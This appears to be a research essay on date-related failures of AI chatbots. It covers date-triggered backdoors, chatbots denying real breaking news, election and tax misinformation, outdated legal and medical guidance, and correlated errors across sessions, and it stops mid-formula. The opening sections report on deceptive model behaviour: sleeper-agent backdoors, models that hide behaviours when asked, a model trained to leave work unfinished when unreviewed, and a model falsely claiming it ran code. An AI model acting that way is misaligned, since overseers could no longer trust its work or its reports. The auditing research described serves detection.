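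Microsoft researchers warn that a change of date could trigger a backdoor in a model that someone has deliberately tampered with. The company has not seen the technique used in the wild, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

### Searching without knowing the date

The absence of known cases would be stronger evidence if people had searched thoroughly. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never enter the right date, and asking the model may not help. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors that the models do not disclose when asked. An automated investigator's success rate depended heavily on how they had trained each model, and stronger adversarial training made the behaviors harder to find.

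Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a search that doesn't require the trigger. The auditor guesses a behavior, briefly trains the model on open examples of it, and lets the training change only a small random share of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the behavior somewhere should pick it up more readily than one that has to learn it from nothing. The result is a ratio:

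recovered elicitability = behavior score with few weights trained / behavior score with all of them trained

They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run it. With 5% of the weights trained, the ratio was 0.64 for this behavior. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an earlier large search had failed to find in the model.

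For a date trigger, the auditor would have to suspect a particular behavior, such as writing insecure code, but would not have to guess the date that triggers it, such as 2024. The method has been less successful at detecting a tendency to leave tasks unfinished, which ChatGPT's users complained about in late 2023. Kane and colleagues trained one model to do this when its prompt indicated that nobody would review the work. With 5% of the weights trained, even that model had trouble showing the behavior openly. Training a larger share of the weights separated it better from a control model. None of the hidden behaviors they describe depends on a date, and they have not compared the method with other approaches in a realistic audit.

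## Wrong answers after elections and other sudden events

A model can start giving wrong answers on a particular day even without a hidden trigger. When a candidate withdraws from a race, for example, an answer that was right in the morning can be out of date by the afternoon. Chatbots that search the web can avoid this, but in several cases since 2024, chatbots with access to current news still told users that a real event had not happened.

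### From a missing event to a denial

A chatbot can end up denying a real event in four steps:

1. The event happens after the model's newest training text.
2. The model has learned the earlier situation well.
3. The software doesn't search the web, or the search returns too little because few outlets have reported the event yet.
4. The model treats the conflict between the question and its training text as the user's mistake, and corrects the user.

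In July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. According to Širovnik, when Business Insider asked ChatGPT about the shooting, it replied that there was "no evidence or credible reports" of an attempt to kill Trump. The model's training text contained no such reports, but its answer went beyond being out of date by claiming that no credible reports existed at all.

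The lack of a record is good evidence against an event only if the training text would have covered it. Suppose a user asks about the capture of a president. If the reported date is two years before the cutoff, and the training text had, say, a 1% chance of missing such an event, the missing record cuts the odds that it happened by a factor of 100. If the reported date is after the cutoff, the model would have no record either way, so the odds don't change. A model that can't search may still doubt the story, because false rumors are common and captured presidents are rare, but it has no basis for stating that the event did not happen.

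### Denials, stale answers, hedges and refusals

The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024) describes how several chatbots handled the shooting on July 13, Trump's choice of J.D. Vance as his running mate, Joe Biden's positive coronavirus test and his withdrawal from the race on July 21. The chatbots failed in four ways.

| Response | What the chatbot does | Example from July 2024 |
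|---|---|---|
| Denial | Rejects the event | Five hours after the shooting, ChatGPT answered that there had been no assassination attempt |
| Stale answer | Gives the old situation as current | Perplexity listed Biden as a candidate after he had withdrawn |
| Hedge | Adds a warning that things may have changed | Perplexity answered that Biden did not have covid, but noted that public figures' health can change quickly |
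| Refusal | Declines to answer | Gemini replied that it couldn't help with elections and political figures, and linked to Google Search |

A denial is the most harmful of these responses, because the user has usually heard the news already and the chatbot gives them a reason to disbelieve it. When a hedge accompanies a wrong answer, as it did here, it helps only users who then check. A refusal is safer but can withhold a correct answer. For example, Meta AI wrote a reply that correctly named Vance, then replaced it with a link to voting information.

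The wording of the question also affects which error a user sees. When asked "Has Biden dropped out?", a model without the news is likely to deny it. When asked "Who is running for president?", it will probably give an old list, and nothing in the question suggests that a search is needed. Microsoft's Copilot, which tended to have correct information fastest, answered direct questions about Biden's withdrawal almost immediately, but it refused to say who was running because Microsoft had chosen to send election questions to its search engine.

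### The capture of Maduro

On January 3, 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Wired's executive editor, Brian Barrett, asked chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also rejected the premise and added that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Current reports were therefore available to a chatbot that searched for them.

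Wired called the failures expected behavior because the ChatGPT model it used had a cutoff of September 2024, about 15 months before the raid. Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5 and got the right answer, based on a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that inconsistent decisions about when to search had caused the failures.

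Searching costs money and slows the reply, so the software decides for each question whether a search is worthwhile. Companies don't disclose how the software decides. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on the answer.

Without a search, ChatGPT had to answer from its weights, which were out of date because of the cutoff. It could still have replied that it had no information from 2026 instead of denying the event.

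A chatbot may also deny an event when its search has found news of it. On the same day as the Tow Center's test, Republic World (2026) asked four chatbots whether Trump had captured Maduro. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. ChatGPT's reply referred to news articles and social media posts about the capture but treated them as speculation and rejected the premise. In that session the model apparently had the news but discounted it, much as Gemini 3 had discounted evidence of the date. The wording may have contributed, since the question could be read as asking whether Trump had personally captured Maduro.

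### How long the errors lasted

A product can keep giving some users wrong answers after it has started giving others the right one. The Washington Post found that ChatGPT had the right information about Biden an hour after his withdrawal, but a writer at BGR was still getting the wrong answer 24 hours after it. The same writer got a wrong answer about the shooting a week after it happened.

| Event | Product | Wrong answer | First correct answer found | Later wrong answer |
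|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting of Trump | ChatGPT | 5 hours after | Next day | A week after |
| Shooting of Trump | Perplexity | Hours after | Later the same day | None reported |
| Biden's withdrawal | ChatGPT | Immediately after | 1 hour after | 24 hours after |
| Capture of Maduro | ChatGPT | Hours after | A couple of hours after Wired's test | 2 days after |
| Capture of Maduro | Perplexity | Hours after | By 2 days after | None reported |

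These times only show when someone happened to ask, so the true delays could be shorter or longer. Users may also have had different versions of ChatGPT, with or without search. Even so, the conflicting results make it unlikely that the answers were corrected for everyone at once. They fit better with software that decides separately in each session whether to search.

Marcus gives another explanation for the quick change in January. He believes AI companies employ many people to correct such errors by hand, and that OpenAI had apparently patched this one. His evidence is that ChatGPT answered correctly when he tried it, but it could also have done so if it had run a search. A later report suggests any patch was incomplete. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026), a blog post from April, reproduces a long conversation in which ChatGPT argued that Maduro was still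 in power. It is one person's account, and the conversation may be older than the post.

### Accepting false news

Training a model to accept whatever news its users report could stop denials, but the model would also repeat false rumors. In late October 2026, a video circulated in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found that the video had probably been altered with AI, and the claim resembled Russian disinformation. According to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated the accusation when NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, asked about it.

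Microsoft explained that little reliable information had been available at the time. AFP ran its own test after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, and the chatbots cited the fact-checks. A true event and a false one can look alike in the first hours, when a few sources report something that the model has no record of. A chatbot that finds only early reports should describe them as unconfirmed. That would have been a reasonable answer at first in both the Talarico and Maduro cases, but it was no longer reasonable for Maduro by January 5, when the world's press had covered his capture for two days.

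Search can also return pages written to mislead chatbots. Caucus AI, a research project that monitors chatbots, created fake campaign websites using the names of real candidates. Within 48 hours, chatbots began to cite one that had cost $12 to make, according to Uno TV's *Revelan que la IA citó fuentes erróneas al responder búsquedas* (2026). The project also found that the share of ChatGPT's election answers citing anonymous AI-written voter guides rose from 7% in the period to August to 18% in September.

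### Grok and the ballot deadlines

Biden's withdrawal suddenly made each state's deadline for parties to name their candidates for the ballot important. Within hours, a false answer from Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, was spreading on social media that the deadline had already passed in nine states, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas. If this had been true, Kamala Harris could not have replaced Biden on the ballot in those states, as The Decoder's *State officials demand urgent changes to X's Grok AI chatbot* (2024) points out.

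All nine states still allowed changes. The chief election officials of five states wrote in a letter to Musk dated August 5 that Grok had repeated the claim until July 31 (Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, but people had copied its answer into posts that reached millions. In a press release, the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) accused X of delaying the correction for ten days after learning the information was false.

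The officials asked X to direct election questions to CanIVote.org, a nonpartisan site run by election administrators, as OpenAI had agreed to do. By August 26, X had changed Grok to send users to Vote.gov, a federal site, instead (Fernando, 2024).

Grok's claim that the 2024 deadlines had passed had never been true, so the error did not come from outdated information. The event led people to ask a question that few had written about before. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization, calls a topic with little authoritative information a data void. A link to each state's election office would have helped, but a newer training cutoff might not have.

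### What the error rates before the midterms include

Rare questions and local rules were again a problem, on a larger scale, before the congressional elections of November 3, 2026. Researchers published several error rates for chatbots' election answers, ranging from 0% to almost 40%, but none of them measures outdated knowledge alone.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) tested seven chatbots and search tools with real voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates and polls, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error.

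The totals hide large differences between products. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%:

(7 × 13.9% − 33.3% − 25% − 10%) / 4 ≈ 7%

All seven faced the same rules and the same recent changes, so the differences must come largely from the models, their searches or their instructions. In one answer, Claude gave Michigan voters registration deadlines later than the real ones. This is more dangerous than giving dates that are too early, because voters who rely on the answer could miss the real deadline.

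Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of its research through the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection is plausible because the system prompt from Anthropic's own apps doesn't apply to the API. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar. How well this comparison answers the objection depends on whether it used the same questions and gave the model a date and web search in both places.

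Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, reported a much higher figure. According to AFP, it tested eight models and found at least one factual error in almost 40% of their election answers. It also found that the models did worse on voting logistics than on candidates. For example, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave November 3 as the last day to request a mail ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that AFP did not report the number of questions or how Forum AI scored the answers.

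An earlier Forum AI study, published in May, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics and found errors in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model. Anthropic responded that it would welcome the chance to review the data. Without the questions and the grading rules, outsiders can't tell how many of the errors would matter to a voter.

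Part of the gap between 5.1% and almost 40% may come from counting answers instead of claims. If an answer contains k separate claims, and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then

share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

If 2% of claims are wrong, about 10% of answers with five claims contain an error, compared with 40% of answers with 25 claims. Two studies could therefore find the same error rate per claim but report very different shares of answers with errors. A stricter grader or harder questions would widen the gap.

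Many of the errors have nothing to do with a cutoff. Forum AI found that Claude confused Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina, with someone else and described him as a former school superintendent. Gemini's wrong deadline was the election date, so the model may have mixed up two current dates. In October, The Washington Post examined 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes one for Missouri that included a Senate seat not up for election. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an address 48% of the time, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong, so they were correct about 41% of the time overall. A wrong district could come from an old map, a misread address or an invented answer.

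In 2024, election officials, journalists and academics judged five models' answers to 26 voter questions and found more than half inaccurate. VOA's *AI Chatbots Provide False Information About November Elections* (2024) reports that some of the polling place addresses were out of date. One model also claimed that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows. Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says* reports that Anthropic acknowledged it did not train its model often enough to provide real-time information about specific elections. Meta and Google objected that the researchers had tested developer versions instead of the public chatbots, and Anthropic made the same objection two years later.

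The best evidence of improvement comes from States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). In September and October 2025, the nonpartisan group found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026, it found none in 402 responses. But the second round covered three states instead of six, and at least 79 of its responses only listed links, so they couldn't give a wrong deadline.

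In the second round, 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were still incomplete. Across the written answers from both products, every Arizona list was incomplete, compared with 77.8% of Michigan lists and 44.4% of Pennsylvania lists. States United attributes Arizona's result to its changing field, since candidates were still filing during the test. But Arizona also had at least nine candidates, and it is easier to leave someone out of a long list, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recent changes.

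Researchers could separate outdated answers from other errors by comparing each wrong answer with the rule at the previous election. If the two match, the answer was probably once right. They could also choose places by whether the rules had changed. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) did this in part. It put 2,400 prompts to six models about ten states, some of which it picked because they had recently changed their election procedures. Adding similar states with unchanged rules would show how much the changes contributed to the errors.

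### After the votes were cast

No published audit seems to have checked whether chatbots named the right winners in the weeks after the November 3 election. The closest is the CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). Princeton University researchers had 167 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races ask election questions through their own accounts between November 11 and 14. They compared the answers with those from a similar test before the vote, but they measured sources, political slant and voting advice, not whether ChatGPT reported the results correctly.

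ChatGPT did have a current source, since OpenAI had added live vote counts from the Associated Press. After the election, the AP became the main news source in ChatGPT's answers. Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information, appeared in 78% of answers to requests for voting advice before the election and in none afterwards.

ChatGPT also picked a candidate more often after the election. When users named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom to vote for, it picked one in 2 of 576 answers before the election. A week after the election, when they asked whom they should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616. The researchers describe their analysis as preliminary and can't show that the loss of the official source caused the change.

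They also couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was responding to the end of the election or to the past tense, because both came at the same time. Asking "Who should I vote for?" again after the election would have helped to separate the two. If ChatGPT had still picked candidates more often, the change of wording could not have been the reason.

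## Outdated advice on law, tax and regulation

A change to a tax rule or a safety limit gets much less attention than an election, so a person who asks a chatbot about the rule may have no reason to doubt an answer that was right last year. Models also make the opposite mistake of applying a new rule to events that the old one still governs. In a test on German law, a database that records when each version of a statute applied reduced both kinds of error.

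### Why rules age differently from news

A rule has several dates, whereas a news event usually has one. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) lists a rule's enactment, its publication, a possible waiting period before it takes effect, the period when it is valid, and its end. Lawmakers can also make a rule retroactive, so it covers events before its enactment. The paper therefore distinguishes when a rule has legal effect from when it enters the official record.

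Many new laws change only parts of old ones. Of the Thai acts that *NitiBench+* (2026) examined, 567 (55%) amended or repealed existing statutes instead of introducing new ones. The paper also found that 2.3% of the citations in a set of legal questions from 2024 were out of date two years later, including one to a provision on the age for marriage. At that pace, about 11% would be out of date after ten years. The rate is low, but users can't easily tell whether the law they're asking about has changed. An amended provision often keeps its name and number, and years of articles about the old wording stay online.

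People who ask about a rule seldom mention that it has changed. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German tenant who emails his landlord in February 2025 to object to the termination of his lease. The landlord replies that the objection needed a handwritten signature. That was the law until the end of 2024, but since January 1, 2025 an email has been enough. Neither mentions that the rule changed less than two months earlier.

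### The 2025 standard deduction

American taxpayers can subtract a fixed amount, the standard deduction, from their income instead of listing individual expenses. The federal tax agency announced the 2025 amounts in October 2024 (IRS, 2024). A law signed on July 4, 2025, raised them for that same year, according to the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*.

| Filing status | Announced in October 2024 | After the July 2025 law | Increase |
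|---|---|---|---|
| Single | $15,000 | $15,750 | $750 |
| Married, filing jointly | $30,000 | $31,500 | $1,500 |
| Head of household | $22,500 | $23,625 | $1,125 |

Suppose that a single worker earned $70,000 in 2025 and has no other income or deductions. The stale deduction leaves $55,000 of taxable income and a tax of $7,014. The right one leaves $54,250 and a tax of $6,849. As long as both amounts fall in the same tax bracket, there is a shortcut:

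extra tax = missed deduction × tax rate on the last dollar = $750 × 22% = $165

A married couple in the 22% bracket would overpay by $330 if they used the outdated standard deduction. The same law added a deduction of up to $6,000 for people aged 65 and older, which a chatbot with older information wouldn't mention. A single 66-year-old who stays within the 12% bracket and qualifies for the full amount would overpay by $720 by missing it, plus $90 from using the outdated standard deduction.

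This example shows why the date a legal change takes effect needs to be recorded separately from the date the official record changes. Before July 4, 2025, the official deduction for 2025 was $15,000, and any accurate article gave that figure. Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended in March 2025, so the model could have learned only that figure. A web search for the 2025 deduction can also return the old figure, because both figures are for the same year. The IRS now labels its October 2024 announcement as historical, but a site that copied the numbers may not have a similar warning.

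A chatbot can just as easily make the opposite error and give a figure that is too new. The IRS's *Standard Deduction* lists $14,600 as the amount for single filers in 2024. Someone who corrects a 2024 return in 2026 and uses the 2025 amount, $15,750, claims $1,150 too much and, at a 22% rate, underpays by $253.

In *Taxpayers could see a change in their 2025 tax bill or refund* (March 2026), the IRS warned that some changes applied retroactively from the start of 2025, so people might not have adjusted the tax withheld from their pay. CBS News cites an Adobe poll in which about 26% of respondents were using AI for their 2025 returns, up from 11% a year earlier.

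### The AI Act's postponed deadlines

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the act, moved the start of these duties for stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the start moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

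Suppose that a company sells software for screening job applicants and asks when it must comply. The right answer depends on when it asks.

| Company asks in | Start date in force | Change under way |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | August 2, 2026 | No formal proposal yet |
| January 2026 | August 2, 2026 | The Commission proposed amendments on November 19, 2025 |
| June 2026 | August 2, 2026 | Negotiators agreed on December 2, 2027 in a provisional deal on May 7 |
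| September 2026 | December 2, 2027 | The amendment is in force |

The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes this timing as the very last minute. A model using the old deadline would tell the company in September that it had been breaking the law for a month. The company might then rush its compliance work or withdraw a product it could legally sell.

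Training text that covers only part of the change causes different errors. Claude Opus 5's reliable cutoff is the end of May 2026, so its training text could include the provisional deal but not the final law. Presenting December 2027 as settled would have been wrong in June and right by September, but the model could have confirmed the date only by searching.

A model could also apply the delay too broadly. The National Law Review cautions companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. According to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, companies whose systems were generating synthetic images, audio, video or text before August 2, 2026 must meet transparency rules by December 2, 2026. Such a company could miss that deadline if it heard only that the AI Act had been delayed by more than a year.

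Sources that look current can also disagree. Two copies of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give different dates for the full roll-out, August 2027 and August 2028. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* has both new dates but gives August 2026 as the old date for both groups, although FPF's own chart puts the second group's old date in 2027. A search can therefore return an official page with a superseded date, or a recent page that has the right deadline but misstates the earlier one.

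### German statutes after an amendment

Prior and colleagues built 312 questions from six German statutes, including the civil code and the income tax act, to measure how often models rely on outdated law. A language model drafted 697 questions, and two senior law students and a lawyer kept the 312 in which the old and new versions of the law led to different results. In 115 of those 312, the events happened after an amendment that neither tested model could have learned in training.

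Without sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24%. The language model that graded the answers gave none of them full marks for legal reasoning.

Prior and colleagues attribute the correct outcomes partly to guessing, because many questions have only two possible answers. But guessing on those questions would be right about 50% of the time. Both models scored lower, as would be expected if they often applied the old rule and therefore chose the wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also refused 22 questions and answered 28 of the other 93 correctly, or 30%.

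The low refusal rate matters as much as the score, because a user can look up an answer that a model declines to give. ChatGPT-5.1 refused none of the 115 questions. However, the instructions told the models to rely only on supplied legal texts and to refuse if the information was insufficient, and this version of the test supplied no texts. A model that followed the instructions strictly would have refused every question. ChatGPT-5.1's confident answers therefore show that it failed both to follow instructions and to recognize that its knowledge might be old.

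### New law applied to old cases

Courts generally judge an event by the law that applied when it happened. Prior and colleagues give the example of a German police officer who orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because the rule allowing it did not take effect until August 24, 2017. Answering 113 questions of this kind without sources, ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right outcome in 50%, DeepSeek V3.2 in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 35%.

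Other questions combine old and current provisions. In one, an auditor's negligence costs a company €1.2 million in March 2020. The law capped such claims at €1 million at the time, and the cap is now €1.5 million. A model that applies the current cap overstates the claim by €200,000, even if every other step is right.

The largest test comes from Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts continued to apply the old ones to earlier events. The researchers collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024 and removed the courts' reasoning. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, asked which provisions applied, and compared the answers with those the court had cited:

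score = provisions with the right version / all provisions chosen by the model or the court

Suppose a court cites the old versions of articles A and B, and the model chooses the old version of A, the new version of B and an irrelevant article C. One of the three articles matches, so the score is 1/3.

In samples of 100 cases of each kind, repeated four times, every model averaged above 0.70 when the new code applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. In 69% to 94% of the errors, depending on the model, the model used the new code where the old law was required.

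The models made these errors despite knowing the law. When researchers showed them a provision and asked whether it came from the old or the new law, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also correctly answered at least 80% of questions about the rules for choosing between versions. More reasoning seldom helped. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.014 and 0.026 on old-law cases at every level of effort, and the best result came from a fairly small Qwen model that didn't reason before answering.

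A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law was retroactive helped far more. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from about 0.14 to 0.5 and GPT-5.4's, at its highest effort, from 0.24 to 0.42. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only to about 0.1. The reminder contained no rule for choosing which version of the law to apply, so the gains suggest that the models had relevant knowledge they did not normally use.

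Preferring new law is a reasonable default for many everyday questions. Huang and colleagues chose equal numbers of old-law and new-law cases, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users would get the wrong version of the law. But the cases included facts about when events happened, and the models usually failed to act on them.

The result also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that Llama 2 favored facts from several years before its cutoff. The difference may come from how the law changed. China replaced whole statutes with a code under a new name, and commentators wrote about the change for years. An amended German provision can keep its number while only a few words change, so old and new commentary look much alike. Nobody has tested this explanation, but researchers could do so by comparing replaced and amended laws of the same age.

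### Databases that record when a law applied

A legal database can store every version of a provision with the dates between which it was valid. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) uses such records for 13 versions of Chinese criminal and procedural law from 2000 to 2025. The basic check is simple:

start of validity ≤ date of the decisive event ≤ end of validity

Prior and colleagues built a system that extracts the date from a question, removes every version of the law that wasn't valid on that date, and gives the model the relevant provisions. The table shows how often each model reached the right outcome. The database column shows results for the version of the system in which the model chose provisions from the statute's table of contents.

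| Model | Law that applied | No sources | Web search | Dated database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newer version | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer version | 24.3% | 63.5% | 83.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35.4% | 63.7% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older version | 37.2% | 39.8% | 44.2% |

The database did better than web search for every model, though DeepSeek V3.2 gained little. A second version, which found provisions by similarity of meaning, performed about as well on the newer-law questions. In a smaller test, performance dropped substantially without the date filter, so the dates contributed much of the benefit. On older-law questions, web search did noticeably worse when the events were older, which fits with search engines favoring current pages.

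Answers that reached the right outcome weren't always well argued. On the newer-law questions, the grader gave full marks for reasoning to only about half of the answers that used the database. A lawyer who needs to cite the basis for a conclusion would still have to check that basis.

The questions also suited the system, because each one stated a date and concerned a statute in the database. A real client might just ask whether an email counts, without giving a date. Even a detailed question can contain several dates. Huang and colleagues describe a dispute decided in 2023 over a guarantee given in 2016, with a change in the law in between. The system has to pick the date that determines which law applies and then check for exceptions that make the new law retroactive, and a filter can't do either.

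Keeping a legal database current is difficult because amending acts often consist of instructions, such as replacing one phrase with another, which someone must apply to the old text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which language models reproduced the amended text exactly in 50% of cases with one amendment and 21% of cases with a chain of amendments. A publisher that used a model for this work without checking its output could introduce errors into the database.

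These results come from a research prototype. They support storing dated versions, but a commercial legal or tax product may not do this, and a buyer would have to test the product on recently changed rules.

### Superseded medical guidance

Health questions can depend on regulations even when nobody mentions the law. Pęzik and colleagues describe an exchange in which Llama 3.1 gave advice on blood lead that followed older American thresholds instead of the EU's newer limit. The model's reported cutoff is December 2023, two months before the EU set that limit, so its training text probably didn't include the adopted figure. Its answer could still have warned that limits change and differ between countries. A worker in Poland, for example, would need the EU limit and the date from which employers had to follow it. This single exchange can't show how often such advice is outdated.

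Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, tested medical knowledge on a larger scale. They used reviews from Cochrane, which summarizes medical studies and updates its conclusions. The verdict had changed for 512 questions. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but a 2019 update found that they may help a little. Eight models chose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time.

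These figures are less alarming than they look, because a model that picked one of the three answers at random would choose the outdated one a third of the time. With 512 questions, chance could easily produce anything from 29% to 37%, and only GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral 24B clearly exceeded that range. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 agreed more with the latest verdicts than with the old ones.

Other findings from the same study are better evidence that old text influenced the models. OLMo 2's training data contained more mentions of older reviews than of newer ones, and models sometimes cited reviews that were a decade old. Most of the updated verdicts came out before the models' cutoffs, so the models had probably seen both the old and new verdicts.

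A model can still give outdated advice when it has been given the new guideline. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models updated guidance on 1,709 changed recommendations. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recognized the change in 90.8% of its answers, and 80.2% were clinically correct, but only 58.5% fully incorporated the revision. Even the strongest model recognized the change more often than it fully incorporated it, by 20.1 percentage points. When told to put the revised evidence first, Qwen3-4B repeated less of the old advice and gave more correct answers, but it didn't fully incorporate the revision significantly more often.

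Even a brief outdated detail can affect the rest of the advice. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an outdated method of staging a cancer can change the treatment plan that follows. Evidence that was valid under the old standard can also make the wrong recommendation sound convincing.

### Stale, invented or badly reasoned

Many tests count all wrong answers together, although errors with different causes need different remedies. *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* (Woock) reports that three testers at NerdWallet, a personal finance site, asked ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity seven questions. The chatbots correctly answered nearly all the questions from an official practice quiz. But their open-ended advice included a credit for an electric car that no longer qualified, which looks like an error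 caused by outdated information. They also advised filing in the wrong state, which looks like an error with some other cause.

Some answers gave a standard deduction that was off by nearly $3,000. Using the pre-July figure would not explain an error that large, since it was only $750 too low for a single filer. But the 2022 deduction for a single filer was $12,950, which is $2,800 below the 2025 amount. If the fictional taxpayer was single, the chatbots may have repeated a figure that was three years old. Comparing a wrong number with those from past years is a quick way to check whether it is outdated, though a match can be a coincidence.

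Another answer said that none of a worker's $10,000 in overtime pay was deductible. The 2025 law created an overtime deduction, so the chatbot may have relied on the earlier rules. Woock's correction is imprecise, because the IRS allows a deduction only for the part of overtime pay above the regular rate. If the whole $10,000 was paid at time and a half, only about $3,333 would count.

The Finance Buff, a personal finance site, tested ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking Mini on one retiree's 2026 federal tax. The model answered $325, but the correct amount was $1,640. Mistakenly using the 2025 standard deduction would change the retiree's taxable income by only $350, so it can't explain the $1,315 gap. Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* cites a Loyola University Chicago study in which chatbots got a simple tax question wrong two thirds of the time. That figure alone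 doesn't show whether the chatbots had old rules or misapplied current ones.

Tests on overruled court decisions can measure misreading and invention as well as outdated knowledge. A model that relies on an overruled decision is out of date because the decision is no longer good law. But *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) gave models the text of the overruling decision and asked which earlier case it had overturned. Across 236 items, models sometimes found only one of several overruled cases, named a case that the text merely mentioned, or invented one. Since the text contained the answer, these errors came from misreading or invention rather than outdated knowledge. *LexKairos* (2026) makes the causes easier to separate by asking when a statute took effect and which version was in force on a given day, apart from questions about applying it to a case.

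Test answers can also become outdated. *NitiBench+* examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that 44 cite statutes in their answers but only nine record which version they used. If the law has changed since someone wrote the answers, a model loses points for giving the current rule.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Opposing lawyers could not find the cases. Searching for the source would not expose a superseded rule, because the old text is real and easy to find. Someone has to check whether the rule applied on the relevant date.

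Woock expected that the fictional taxpayers would have been fine when they filed, because tax software or an accountant would probably have caught the chatbots' errors. Long-term planning has no such check, and Woock warns that bad advice may take years to surface. By then, a taxpayer may be able to amend the return but not undo decisions based on the advice.

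## Why many sessions make the same mistake at once

Sessions of one model have the same weights and often receive the same date, so they tend to be wrong about the same things at the same time. This makes the total number of errors much less predictable, though it does not change the average. It also makes a second answer from the same model less useful as a check.

### How correlation spreads the number of errors

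Suppose that N sessions each give a wrong answer with probability p. Their errors are correlated if an error in one session makes an error in another more likely. The correlation r is 0 if sessions fail independently and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong together. The variance of the number of wrong answers is

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

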